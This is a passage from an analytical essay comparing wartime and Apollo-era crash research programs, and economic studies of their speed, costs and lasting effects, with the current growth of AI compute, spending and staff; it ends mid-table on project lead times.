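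Wellerstein cites estimates that some 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, about 0.35 percent of the population. That is nearly the same share as the 485,000 Americans who worked on theirs during the war. The Soviet program took five months longer than the American one, counting the American one from December 1941, even though Kurchatov knew that a bomb would work and roughly how to make it. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that the shortage of uranium and the ruined heavy industry slowed it most. An American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, so the Soviet Union had to mine its own, partly with prison labour, and take what it could from occupied countries. Kurchatov said that captured German uranium brought forward his first reactor by about a year.

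Gordin adds that no country has since built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. Later programs had an easier scientific task, and most had much smaller budgets. Their slower pace suggests that for this technology money and industry mattered more than knowing the answer in advance.

### The delay before the decision

The United States took longer to decide on the expansion than to carry it out. The "all out" effort began 26 months after the Committee on Uranium first met, whereas the Army's project took 22 months to reach its peak workforce.

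Historians differ about what ended the delay. In Ord's account, Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to the other scientists. Mark Oliphant, of the British programme, discovered this when he flew over in August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Atomic Archive instead emphasises that Bush and Conant had received a draft through their London office in July and begun work immediately. Both accounts can be true. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December would probably have sped up the programme anyway, so the British report may have brought the decision forward by only some months.

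Ord offers a good reason why governments hesitated. Nobody knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, and a government that spent heavily but not enough would get nothing for its money. The decision to spend is much easier once somebody has shown that such a project can succeed. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which took only a few days to write, reduced this uncertainty at far less expense than any factory could have. The MAUD report's low estimate for a plant may have helped too, since $20 million was easier to approve than the real cost.

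The other governments were slow as well. Soviet leaders received the MAUD summary 47 months before they ordered a crash program, almost as long as the crash program then took. For most of that time they were fighting an invasion, which is a good reason to put off a speculative weapon, but they still showed no urgency in the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered. In October 1941 Roosevelt proposed that Britain and the United States coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. By the time he suggested an equal partnership in June 1942, the Americans no longer needed one, and full cooperation did not come until an agreement in August 1943. Lee counts this among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the United States.

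### How many years?

How much time the crash program saved depends on what would have replaced it. Suppose first that the United States had committed itself in December 1941 but worked at a peacetime pace. Groves came close to estimating the difference in September 1945, when officials asked him how soon the Soviet Union might have a bomb. According to minutes quoted by Gordin, he thought that solving the industrial problems would take five years "by major effort", or seven to ten with normal peacetime emphasis. By that estimate, an ordinary pace would take 1.4 to 2 times as long. Applied to the American program's 43 months, this gives 60 to 86 months and a first test between the end of 1946 and early 1949. The crash effort would then have saved roughly one and a half to three and a half years.

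Groves was guessing, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The Soviet Union needed only four years for the whole effort. But his doubts about the engineers should have affected both of his numbers, so the ratio between them may be more reliable than either. Britain's 69 months also falls inside the range, but one small program in a poorer country is only weak support.

If the United States had made no serious effort until after the war, the delay would probably have been longer. Nobody would have proved that a bomb was possible, and the Soviets would have had no Manhattan Project to spy on. Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years, and the National Security Archive gives the same range. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than August 1945. Two years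 seems high, since only about 20 scientists were available to use the information at first. Without spies the Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, even with Hiroshima to convince Stalin. The crash effort therefore probably saved at least five years in this scenario, but no one can say how much more.

American forecasts of the Soviet bomb fit this reasoning. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that the Soviets would need about five years, and that October intelligence analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The CIA says the analysts hardly changed their forecast until the test. Gordin notes that none of the forecasters allowed for espionage. The predicted dates were too late by about as much time as the spies are supposed to have saved, although forecasters often meant different things by "five years".

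Wellerstein (2013), in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, offers the informed speculation that if the American government had been convinced in 1940 rather than 1941, the first bomb might have been ready by July 1944. Popp and colleagues similarly think a well-funded program could have done the early research much faster. But saving a full year seems optimistic for the plutonium bomb, because nobody isolated plutonium until early 1941 and chemists had to study it before engineers could design a plant. The uranium bomb depended more on building factories, so an earlier start would have helped it more.

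The British share in the saving is harder to judge. Groves said that the United States could have managed without the British. Lee agrees that the Americans would have beaten Germany without them, but doubts that the bomb would have been ready by August 1945. The British physicist James Tuck, for example, suggested the explosive lenses that made an even implosion possible. Somebody else might have thought of them, but the schedule for the plutonium bomb left little room for delay.

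### The programs that people forget

All these estimates concern a program that worked, and people mostly remember the programs that worked. If three programs out of ten save four years each and the other seven save none, the average saving is four years among the successes but only 1.2 years across all ten. Wellerstein describes this selective memory in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). He writes that almost every week someone calls for a new Manhattan Project, whether for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements. People invoke the American "War on Cancer" much less often, though he thinks its reputation as a failure may be undeserved.

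The Manhattan Project nearly came too late. Germany, the enemy it was meant to beat to the bomb, surrendered ten weeks before the first test. The MAUD Committee's report, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, had argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon. The project also cost about five times the $400 million that Bush estimated in December 1942, but few people now criticize it for the overrun.

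Germany's V-2 rocket was a crash program of similar relative size with a much worse result. Popp and colleagues date its formal start to mid-1942, the same time as the Manhattan Project, and put its cost at 2 billion marks. It used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers, of whom about 20,000 died. Production succeeded, with factories making more than 600 rockets a month. Engineers also quickly solved at least one serious problem. Many rockets exploded from the heat of re-entry before they reached the ground, and a layer of glass wool around the explosive helped about 70 percent of them survive until impact. But the rockets couldn't hit a target reliably, and Germany didn't start firing them at Allied cities until September 1944, three months after the landings in Normandy.

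The V-2 program also shows that Germany could have found the money for a plutonium plant, since Hanford cost the equivalent of about half the rocket program. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, backed the rocket in June 1942, after he had given up on an atomic bomb. If Popp and colleagues are right that work on a bomb had to begin by mid-1940, more money could not have produced one in time by then.

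## Economic studies: what speed costs and what the programs left behind

The crash effort on the atomic bomb probably saved at least a year and a half, but nobody ran the same project at an ordinary pace, so we can't tell from the history how much saving that time cost. Economists began studying the general problem around 1960, when the American military was paying to get new aircraft and missiles quickly. They use the term "time-cost trade-off" for the relation between how soon a project finishes and how much it costs.

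### Why faster projects usually cost more

A manager can save time by putting more people on a task, although each extra person adds less than the one before. Managers can also start a step before the previous one has produced all its information, or back several approaches in case some fail. All of this costs money, and the last months saved are the most expensive. M. J. Peck and F. M. Scherer made this argument in a 1962 book on weapons development, after hearing a version of it at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to it.

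Going too slowly can also raise a project's cost, because its offices and managers cost money for as long as it lasts. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks he had these overheads in mind. Schriever may have been right about programs that drag on, but the Manhattan Project built full-scale plants before anyone had tested the methods and then paid to fix the plants, which can't have been the cheapest way to make a bomb.

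Economists summarise the trade-off between time and cost as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when the schedule shrinks by one percent. It is hard to measure because researchers can seldom repeat a project under controlled conditions, as Scherer (1966) notes in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) analysed trade-off curves for 29 product innovations. It used managers' estimates to calculate the most profitable duration for each project, then compared that with the actual duration. The results therefore depend on managers' guesses about schedules they never tried.

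*Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology, found that faster schedules cost more. Speeding up raised costs most in large projects and in projects whose technology nobody had commercialised before. The wartime programs were large and their technology was new, so each month they saved probably cost a lot, though setting up a foreign factory is very different from inventing a radar set.

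### Backing several approaches at once

In an influential example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961, the Air Force wants a new fighter and can't tell in advance which design will turn out well. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. Each has a 40 percent chance of turning out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months.

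If five independent approaches each have a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent, by the same formula as for the bomb project's methods, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies Nelson's numbers to one to five prototypes. Its last column shows the extra cost of the last prototype added, divided by the months it saves.

| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Average cost | Average time (months) | Price per month saved |
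|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 | |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 | below zero |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 | $0.6m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 | $2.2m |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 | $4.8m |

The second prototype pays for itself by making it less likely that the Air Force will have to finish a poor design. After that, each prototype saves less time and costs more than the one before. Nelson assumed that saving a month was worth $1 million to the Air Force, and at that value the best choice is three prototypes. If a month were worth $5 million, as it easily could be in a war, the Air Force should build five.

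Scherer objects that Nelson left out the cheapest option, which is to build one prototype at a time and stop at the first good design. With a limit of three prototypes, the average cost falls to $80.4 million, but the average time rises to 65.7 months. Building five at once is about 23 months faster and costs about $23 million more.

Scherer's 1966 paper shows that this pattern is fairly general. Suppose a laboratory has ten approaches, each of which takes one period to try and has a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 percent however the laboratory schedules them. But if it tries them a few at a time, it can stop after a success and save the cost of the rest.

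| Approaches tried at a time | Average time (periods) | Average number paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves about two periods and costs half an approach more. Going from five at a time to ten saves a third of a period and costs more than three additional approaches, so each unit of time saved costs about forty times as much. Scherer also finds that speed is more expensive when the funder needs a higher chance of success. A funder who wants to be 99 percent sure of success pays 4.3 times as much to try everything at once as to spread the work over 25 periods. For a 50 percent chance, the ratio is 1.4.

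The formula overstates the value of parallel approaches when they share a weakness. Suppose each of five methods has a 50 percent chance of working, but only if a common assumption is true, and the assumption has an 80 percent chance of being true. Each method then has a 40 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 78 percent, compared with 92 percent if their risks were independent, and adding more methods would not raise it above 80 percent. The project's five ways of making uranium-235 and plutonium shared some risks of this sort.

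Lessons from a failed attempt often improve the next one, which is a reason to wait for results before trying another approach, though Scherer finds that such learning doesn't remove the trade-off. Teams working at the same time can also help each other, but only if somebody coordinates them. OSRD's malaria researchers studied thousands of compounds, and Gross and Sampat describe how the program surveyed the candidates and divided them among laboratories to avoid duplicate tests.

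In Scherer's analysis, a funder should keep speeding up a project until saving another month would cost more than a month of the project's benefits is worth. This explains why governments accept so much waste in wartime. Gross and Sampat argue that in a crisis a government loses far less by overspending on research than by underspending. Apollo fits the rule less neatly because much of its value depended on landing by the end of 1969. Saving a month was worth little unless NASA would otherwise have missed that deadline, so much of its spending on speed was in effect insurance against delays.

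### More people on the same approach

Economists often describe diminishing returns to simultaneous research with the formula

output = effort^λ

where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. The value is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, wait for the same equipment or have to take on less able colleagues. At λ = 0.5, ten times the staff produce only about 3.2 times the output.

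The exponent λ also determines how much speed costs. If a project needs a fixed amount of output, multiplying its staff by k divides its duration by k^λ. Cost is staff multiplied by time, so it is multiplied by k^(1−λ), and the elasticity of cost with respect to time has magnitude (1 − λ)/λ.

| λ | Output from ten times the staff | Staff needed to halve the time | Cost of halving the time |
|---|---|---|---|
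| 1 | 10 times | 2 times | no extra cost |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 16 times | 8 times |

Economists have not agreed on a value for the exponent λ. In models of long-run growth they often use a value between a half and one, which they usually assume instead of measuring. When output per researcher falls, it is hard to tell whether too many people are working at once or the easy ideas have run out. Forecasts of AI research use the same exponent and have the same problem.

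Comparing the growth of NASA's patents with that of its budget gives a misleading estimate of λ, because patents appear years after the work. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in the working paper *Moonshot*, count 21 patents that NASA owned or funded in 1961, when the agency was barely three years old, and 256 in 1969, a twelvefold rise. NASA's budget, adjusted for inflation, rose about sevenfold between 1961 and its peak. These figures give a λ of about 1.3, which would mean that researchers became more productive as NASA hired more of them. By the mid-1970s NASA's spending had fallen by more than half, while the number of patents stayed between 150 and 300 a year.

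Wartime physics gives only a range for λ. The number of physicists on war work tripled in the year to spring 1942, which corresponds to a λ of 0.63 if the newcomers were half as productive as the first group, and 0.17 if they were a tenth as productive.

λ also need not be the same in every field. It was probably much higher for natural penicillin, where teams could work in parallel, than for synthetic penicillin, where chemists had to wait for earlier steps.

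### Steps that extra people cannot shorten

Some of a project's steps are serial. If they take up a share s of the original schedule, and extra staff make everything else N times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with many processors. S can't exceed 1/s, however large N becomes. If 20 percent of the work is serial, adding staff can't make the project more than five times as fast. The table combines this limit with diminishing returns.

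| Staff | Speed-up with 20% serial work | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 | Speed-up with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| no limit | 5 | no limit | 5 |

Groves's guess about the Soviet bomb implies that a major effort could make a bomb project 1.4 to 2 times as fast. By the formula, serial steps would then take up at most about 50 to 70 percent of the ordinary schedule. The true share could be far smaller, because even a major effort has a limited staff.

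Managers can also reduce the serial share by accepting more risk, as the Manhattan Project did when it skipped pilot plants and NASA did when it flew all the stages of the Saturn V together. A project with 20 percent serial work and ten times its original staff runs 3.6 times as fast as it originally did. Another tenfold increase in staff raises this to 4.8, but cutting the serial share to 10 percent instead raises it to 5.3 without adding more staff. This helps explain why the largest savings in Apollo's schedule came from decisions about testing.

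Extra staff can even slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this statement, known as Brooks's law, was an oversimplification. New programmers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be writing code. They also increase the number of pairs who may need to talk, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a team of n. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

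A small example shows why adding staff to a late project can delay it further. Ten programmers are joined by ten more, who for two months produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time. If the project had two months to go, it now takes two and a half. If it had four months to go, it takes three and a half, a small gain for twice the staff. The new staff save time only if the project had more than three months to go, or somewhat longer once the time spent on extra conversations is included.

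Crash programs mostly expanded early, when newcomers still had years to become useful. The main exception is Los Alamos, which brought in many more people in the summer of 1944, less than a year before the test. It may have avoided the delays that Brooks's law predicts because many of the newcomers were experienced scientists from the project's other laboratories and because implosion involved many separate problems. A software team close to delivering a single program usually has neither advantage.

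### What OSRD left behind

The programs also affected where Americans did research after the war and what they studied. In *America, Jump-started* (2020, later revised), Gross and Sampat link 2,254 OSRD contracts, and the inventions that came out of them, to the complete record of American patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

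They divide patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. They measure each cluster's exposure by the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded, and compare patenting from 1930 to 1970 in more and less exposed clusters.

Before the war, patenting was growing at about the same rate in clusters with and without later OSRD funding. It jumped in the exposed clusters during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then grew faster than elsewhere for more than twenty years. Clusters with twice the OSRD share of others had about 20 percent more patents a year by 1960, relative to their pre-war level, and 30 percent more by 1970. By then, the most exposed clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. In Middlesex County,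 an extreme case, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, dropped back afterwards, and by 1965 had reached ten times the pre-war level.

Gross and Sampat test several explanations for why a program that ended in 1947 still mattered in 1970. Patents that built directly on OSRD's inventions account for little of the growth, and so do the firms that had produced those inventions. The growth was about the same whether or not a cluster kept receiving a lot of government money. Instead, other firms moved in, new ones started up, and patenting spread across more organisations. The most likely explanation is that firms benefit from being near skilled workers and each other, so a cluster that gets a head start keeps attracting more of both.

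The main reason to doubt that OSRD caused all of this growth is that it chose contractors for their ability, so it may have picked places and fields that were about to grow anyway. The similar growth before the war is good evidence against this for places but weaker evidence for fields, because patents from the 1930s could not have shown the promise of microwave electronics. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose its problems by military need and was responsible for much of the progress that made these fields promising. The effect was strongest in electronics, and it appears only in the five percent of counties that had patented the most before the war.

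The comparison also can't show how much of the growth was new. Clusters with little OSRD funding patented less after the war, so some of the gap may come from inventors and firms moving their work. Gross and Sampat compare American patents with British and French ones to get a national figure. In the fields with the most OSRD funding, American filings rose over 40 percent more than British and French filings, and the difference was smaller in fields with less funding. War damage in Europe can't easily explain this pattern unless it hurt electronics more than other fields.

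Ten institutions received about 60 percent of OSRD's funding, and MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology received almost half. Senator Harley Kilgore complained at the time that this concentration wasted talent elsewhere and slowed the war effort. Nobody can test whether it slowed the war effort, but the patent record supports his prediction that the benefits would go to a few places.

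### What NASA's contracts left behind

The effect of NASA's spending is hard to measure because the agency wanted the best firms, which might have grown without it. Kantor and Whalley get around this by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers chose technologies that spaceflight required or that their own industry was good at, and they had no reason to care which American firms were about to grow. Kantor and Whalley compare the language of these reports with American patents from before 1958 to find the places and industries that already had relevant skills when the space race began.

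They then compared manufacturing in those places before and after 1958, both in transportation equipment and electronics, which received almost 90 percent of NASA's manufacturing contracts, and in other industries. The data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Manufacturing in the favoured places and industries had not been growing unusually fast before 1958.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that employment, capital and output in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. But the firms got bigger without getting more productive, and neighbouring industries and counties had no detectable gains. The effects were no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although the benefits of new technology often take decades to appear.

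The findings of Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* became less favourable to NASA as the paper was revised. The 2023 abstract describes "meaningful economic effects" for the space industries, about the same size as those of other government spending. The abstract published in the American Economic Review in 2025 describes "only modest economic effects". The estimated multiplier, the extra output from each dollar of spending, was 1.6 in the 2023 version. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, puts the published estimate at about 0.3, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The multiplier deserves little weight because it changed so much between versions. The productivity finding also changed. Gross and Sampat describe a 2022 draft as showing that manufacturing productivity grew faster in the counties that space research targeted, but the 2023 and 2025 versions find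 no clear gain.

The study also covers only contractors in manufacturing, so it misses NASA's own research centers, the universities it funded, and any benefit to other industries or countries. The 2023 version calls its estimates of technological spillovers lower bounds for this reason. Universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working for NASA in 1965, but they probably did more of the basic research that others could use.

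### Why the two studies disagree

| | OSRD study | NASA study |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Patents | Manufacturing output, employment and productivity |
| Period | 1930 to 1970 | 1947 to 1992 |
| How it identifies exposed places | Share of wartime patents that OSRD funded | Similarity of pre-1958 patents to later Soviet space technology |
| Main result | Faster patenting for more than 20 years | Larger firms, no gain in productivity |

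The studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. A place can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive, and patents connected with NASA continued after the Moon landing. The methods also differ, because the NASA study predicts which places would get the money, while the OSRD study uses the places that did get it. If OSRD chose places that would have done well anyway, its effect looks larger than it was.

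Still, the programs probably had different effects. OSRD funded microwave electronics when the field hardly existed and the federal government paid for almost no outside research. NASA began when the military was already a large customer for electronics and aircraft. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo sped up and combined existing ideas without adding much new knowledge, which agrees with Logsdon's view that the landing needed no major innovation.

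Other economists find larger benefits from public research as a whole. Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026), in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, report that federal research spending had strong and persistent effects on the American economy between 1947 and 2018. They study all such spending, most of which was not for crash programs, so their findings and those of Kantor and Whalley could both be right. Mazzucato is a prominent advocate of ambitious public missions, which is a reason to look closely at the method but not to dismiss the result.

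### Did other research shrink?

Both studies compare places or industries, so neither measures how much total American research output rose during the war. The gap between two places can widen because one gains, because the other loses, or because people move from one to the other. Kantor and Whalley found that inventors did move toward places with space industries, but too few to change their national estimate.

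The patent record gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If the government funded one in eight patents at the peak, and none of these inventions would have existed otherwise, its funding raised total patenting by one-seventh. If the same inventors would have patented just as much on civilian problems, the gain was zero. Patents are a poor measure of war research, much of which ended up in reports, training and equipment, so the calculation is little guide to its military value. But it shows that one kind of research can grow enormously while the total grows little or not at all.

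Universities and firms had shelved peacetime projects by 1942, which is direct evidence that other research fell. Gross and Sampat write that the war interrupted research in some fields while it pushed others forward. In 2021 they listed the harm to neglected fields among the questions economists had yet to answer.

The harm may have lasted beyond the war. In their comparison of American and foreign inventors, Americans' postwar patenting may have declined slightly relative to that of foreigners in fields with little OSRD funding. The effect is small and uncertain, and it could reflect researchers choosing electronics because it had become more exciting.

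## Figures on AI research today, set beside the historical ones

A few companies are now expanding AI research about as fast as OSRD and the Rad Lab grew in their early years, but with private money and in peacetime. Much of their spending goes to compute, which analysts usually measure in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

### Spending as a share of the economy

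Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that American investment in AI data centers and their equipment was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That matches NASA's share in the Apollo years and is twice the Manhattan Project's. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with an average of 0.7 percent from 2015 to 2022.

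No official statistic separates AI from other computing, so Juniewicz extends the old trend in computer spending and attributes everything above it to AI. The estimate leaves out what American companies build abroad. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) gets a higher figure from company accounts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the same quarter, equivalent to 2 percent of GDP, though not all of it was for AI. Much of the money goes abroad to buy equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve economists on the "high import-content of the equipment", whereas the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on American construction.

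Only part of this investment is for research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to run its products. Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably use less than half of the world's AI compute between them. If the other four divide theirs as OpenAI does, less than a quarter of all AI compute goes to these companies' research. A quarter of 0.8 percent is 0.2 percent of GDP, about three times OSRD's share in its peak year and half of the Manhattan Project's. This estimate is crude because it applies worldwide proportions to American investment and leaves out salaries and research by other organizations.

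### Growth in compute and staff

The table compares the growth of AI inputs with some of the historical series. Most of the AI figures are Epoch AI's estimates, because companies publish little about their compute.

| Input | Series | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Manhattan Project, monthly spending | Jan 1943 to Jan 1944 | 2.4 |
| Money | OSRD budget | 1940–41 to 1942–43 | 5.3 |
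| Money | Anthropic, compute spending | 2023 to 2026 | 6 |
| Money | OpenAI, compute spending | to 2026 | 7.6 |
| Money | NASA budget | 1960 to 1965 | 18 |
| Money | US computing infrastructure, share of GDP | 2022 to early 2026 | about 36 |
| Compute | Training runs of leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 |
| Compute | OpenAI, computing capacity | Dec 2023 to Dec 2025 | 5.9 |
| Compute | Largest data center, computing capacity | Aug 2024 to May 2026 | 7 |
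| Compute | AI chips sold per quarter, computing power | since 2024 | 9 |
| Compute | Largest data center, power | since mid-2024 | 10 |
| People | Rad Lab, all staff | 1940 to 1945 | 8.0 |
| People | NASA human spaceflight center, all staff | 1958 to 1963 | 9.0 |
| People | OpenAI, all staff | Feb 2023 to Mar 2026 | 10.3 |
| AI labor | OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents | 2026 | about 1 |

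AI spending and compute have grown about as fast as OSRD's budget did in its first two years, but for much longer. OSRD's budget doubled four and a half times before it levelled off. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, or 13 doublings. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and compute fivefold, so most of the growth came from spending more. The rest came largely from better chips, since a dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance each year. The wartime programs had no similar gain, because the number of physicists a dollar could hire did not rise each year.

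Epoch AI's series for the largest data center has only ten successive records, starting with xAI's Colossus 1, which opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in August 2024. When its analysts varied the estimates at random to allow for errors, the doubling time ranged from five to ten months. An earlier paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems in a database of more than 500. Record power has grown more slowly than record computing capacity, which implies that the largest sites get about 40 percent more computing from each watt every year.

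The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in computing power understates growth in the number of AI agents companies can run, because agents depend heavily on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

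OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's. It quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Some of this growth is reallocation, much like radar's growth in 1940, because no one else can use the chips OpenAI rents. If the five leading developers now hold just under half of the world's compute, taking over all the rest would give them little more than one further doubling.

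Staff have grown more slowly than compute. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 by the end of that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and, citing the Financial Times, that it planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. At that pace OpenAI's staff would double in just under eleven months, close to its average since 2023. The staff of NASA's human spaceflight center doubled about every twelve months after Kennedy's speech, starting from about 800.

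These counts include salespeople and product staff, just as the Rad Lab's later payroll included mechanics and secretaries, so they are a poor measure of the number of researchers. OpenAI had little to sell before 2023, so its research staff has probably grown more slowly than the total. Even with these flawed counts, it is clear that OpenAI's computing power has grown much faster than its staff, from about 130 H100-equivalents per employee at the end of 2023 to about 390 two years later.

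### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government took over the effort. They measured its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and assumed that the government would pool the private companies' compute and spend as large a share of GDP as the country spent on NASA in the Apollo years. Their estimate multiplies

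compute = spending × hardware share × speed per dollar × running time × utilisation

Berg and Ho estimated that the project could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which would be 500 times the largest run when they made the estimate and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Their figure draws on two calculations. The first assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year and 30 percent more in each later year. The run lasts 100 days and uses 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the speed. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, gives the project 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

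They estimate that putting the companies' compute under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times the compute it has now, which accounts for about one of the two years. They assume money and political support, and leave out the rise in chip prices that such a large order would cause. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that each jump in scale needs trial runs first, which take time whatever the budget. These are serial steps, like the Saturn V's test flights.

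The $5 billion committed to the Genesis Mission is about a fiftieth of one year's spending in this scenario, but private companies were already investing the assumed 0.8 percent of GDP by early 2026. The United States has not pooled these companies' compute, so the two-year estimate now depends mainly on whether it does.

In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger, and if training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach that size in early 2029. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so newer models may well have used more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in growth to a shortage of chips, the time it takes to build data centers, and more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

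The shortage of chips is now a less convincing explanation. By November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If 27 million chips could do 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, Colossus 2 could do 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time, more than thirty times the compute used to train Grok 4. But its owner rents some of its capacity to other companies, and a developer that uses a site for one run for 100 days gives up many experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other research rather than final training runs, so the size of the largest run is an incomplete measure of how much research a company does.

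### Memory, power and money

AI chips slow down when they have to wait for data, and the Federal Reserve (2026) described the high-bandwidth memory that supplies it as "becoming a binding constraint as models scale." The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of this memory and about 70 percent of the world's ordinary computer memory. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expected shipments of phones and PCs each to fall by about 14 percent in 2026.

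This is reallocation again, with phone makers losing memory as universities lost their physicists. A buyer that already has half of a fixed supply can double its share only once, which would take about nine months if its purchases grew as fast as sales of AI computing power. An important difference is that manufacturers can build new memory factories in a few years, while training an experienced physicist took ten.

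Berg and Ho did not expect power to delay a national project. The 27 million chips they envisaged would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The largest sites are only now approaching one gigawatt, which Epoch AI says is about what a million American homes use. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 7.4 gigawatts in the spring of 2029. A project that spread its training run over several sites could start sooner, though companies have so far linked separate campuses only at a smaller scale.

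Money is a looser constraint, but no longer a negligible one. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at the five big cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep growing. An August study of Anthropic on the same site found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share filing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The commitments equal about twenty years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is counting on its revenue to keep growing very fast.

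### Why bigger projects take longer to start

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would slow even if the money were available, because larger projects have longer lead times between planning a new AI model and releasing it. Lead times lengthen because each increase in scale requires something that takes longer to obtain.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
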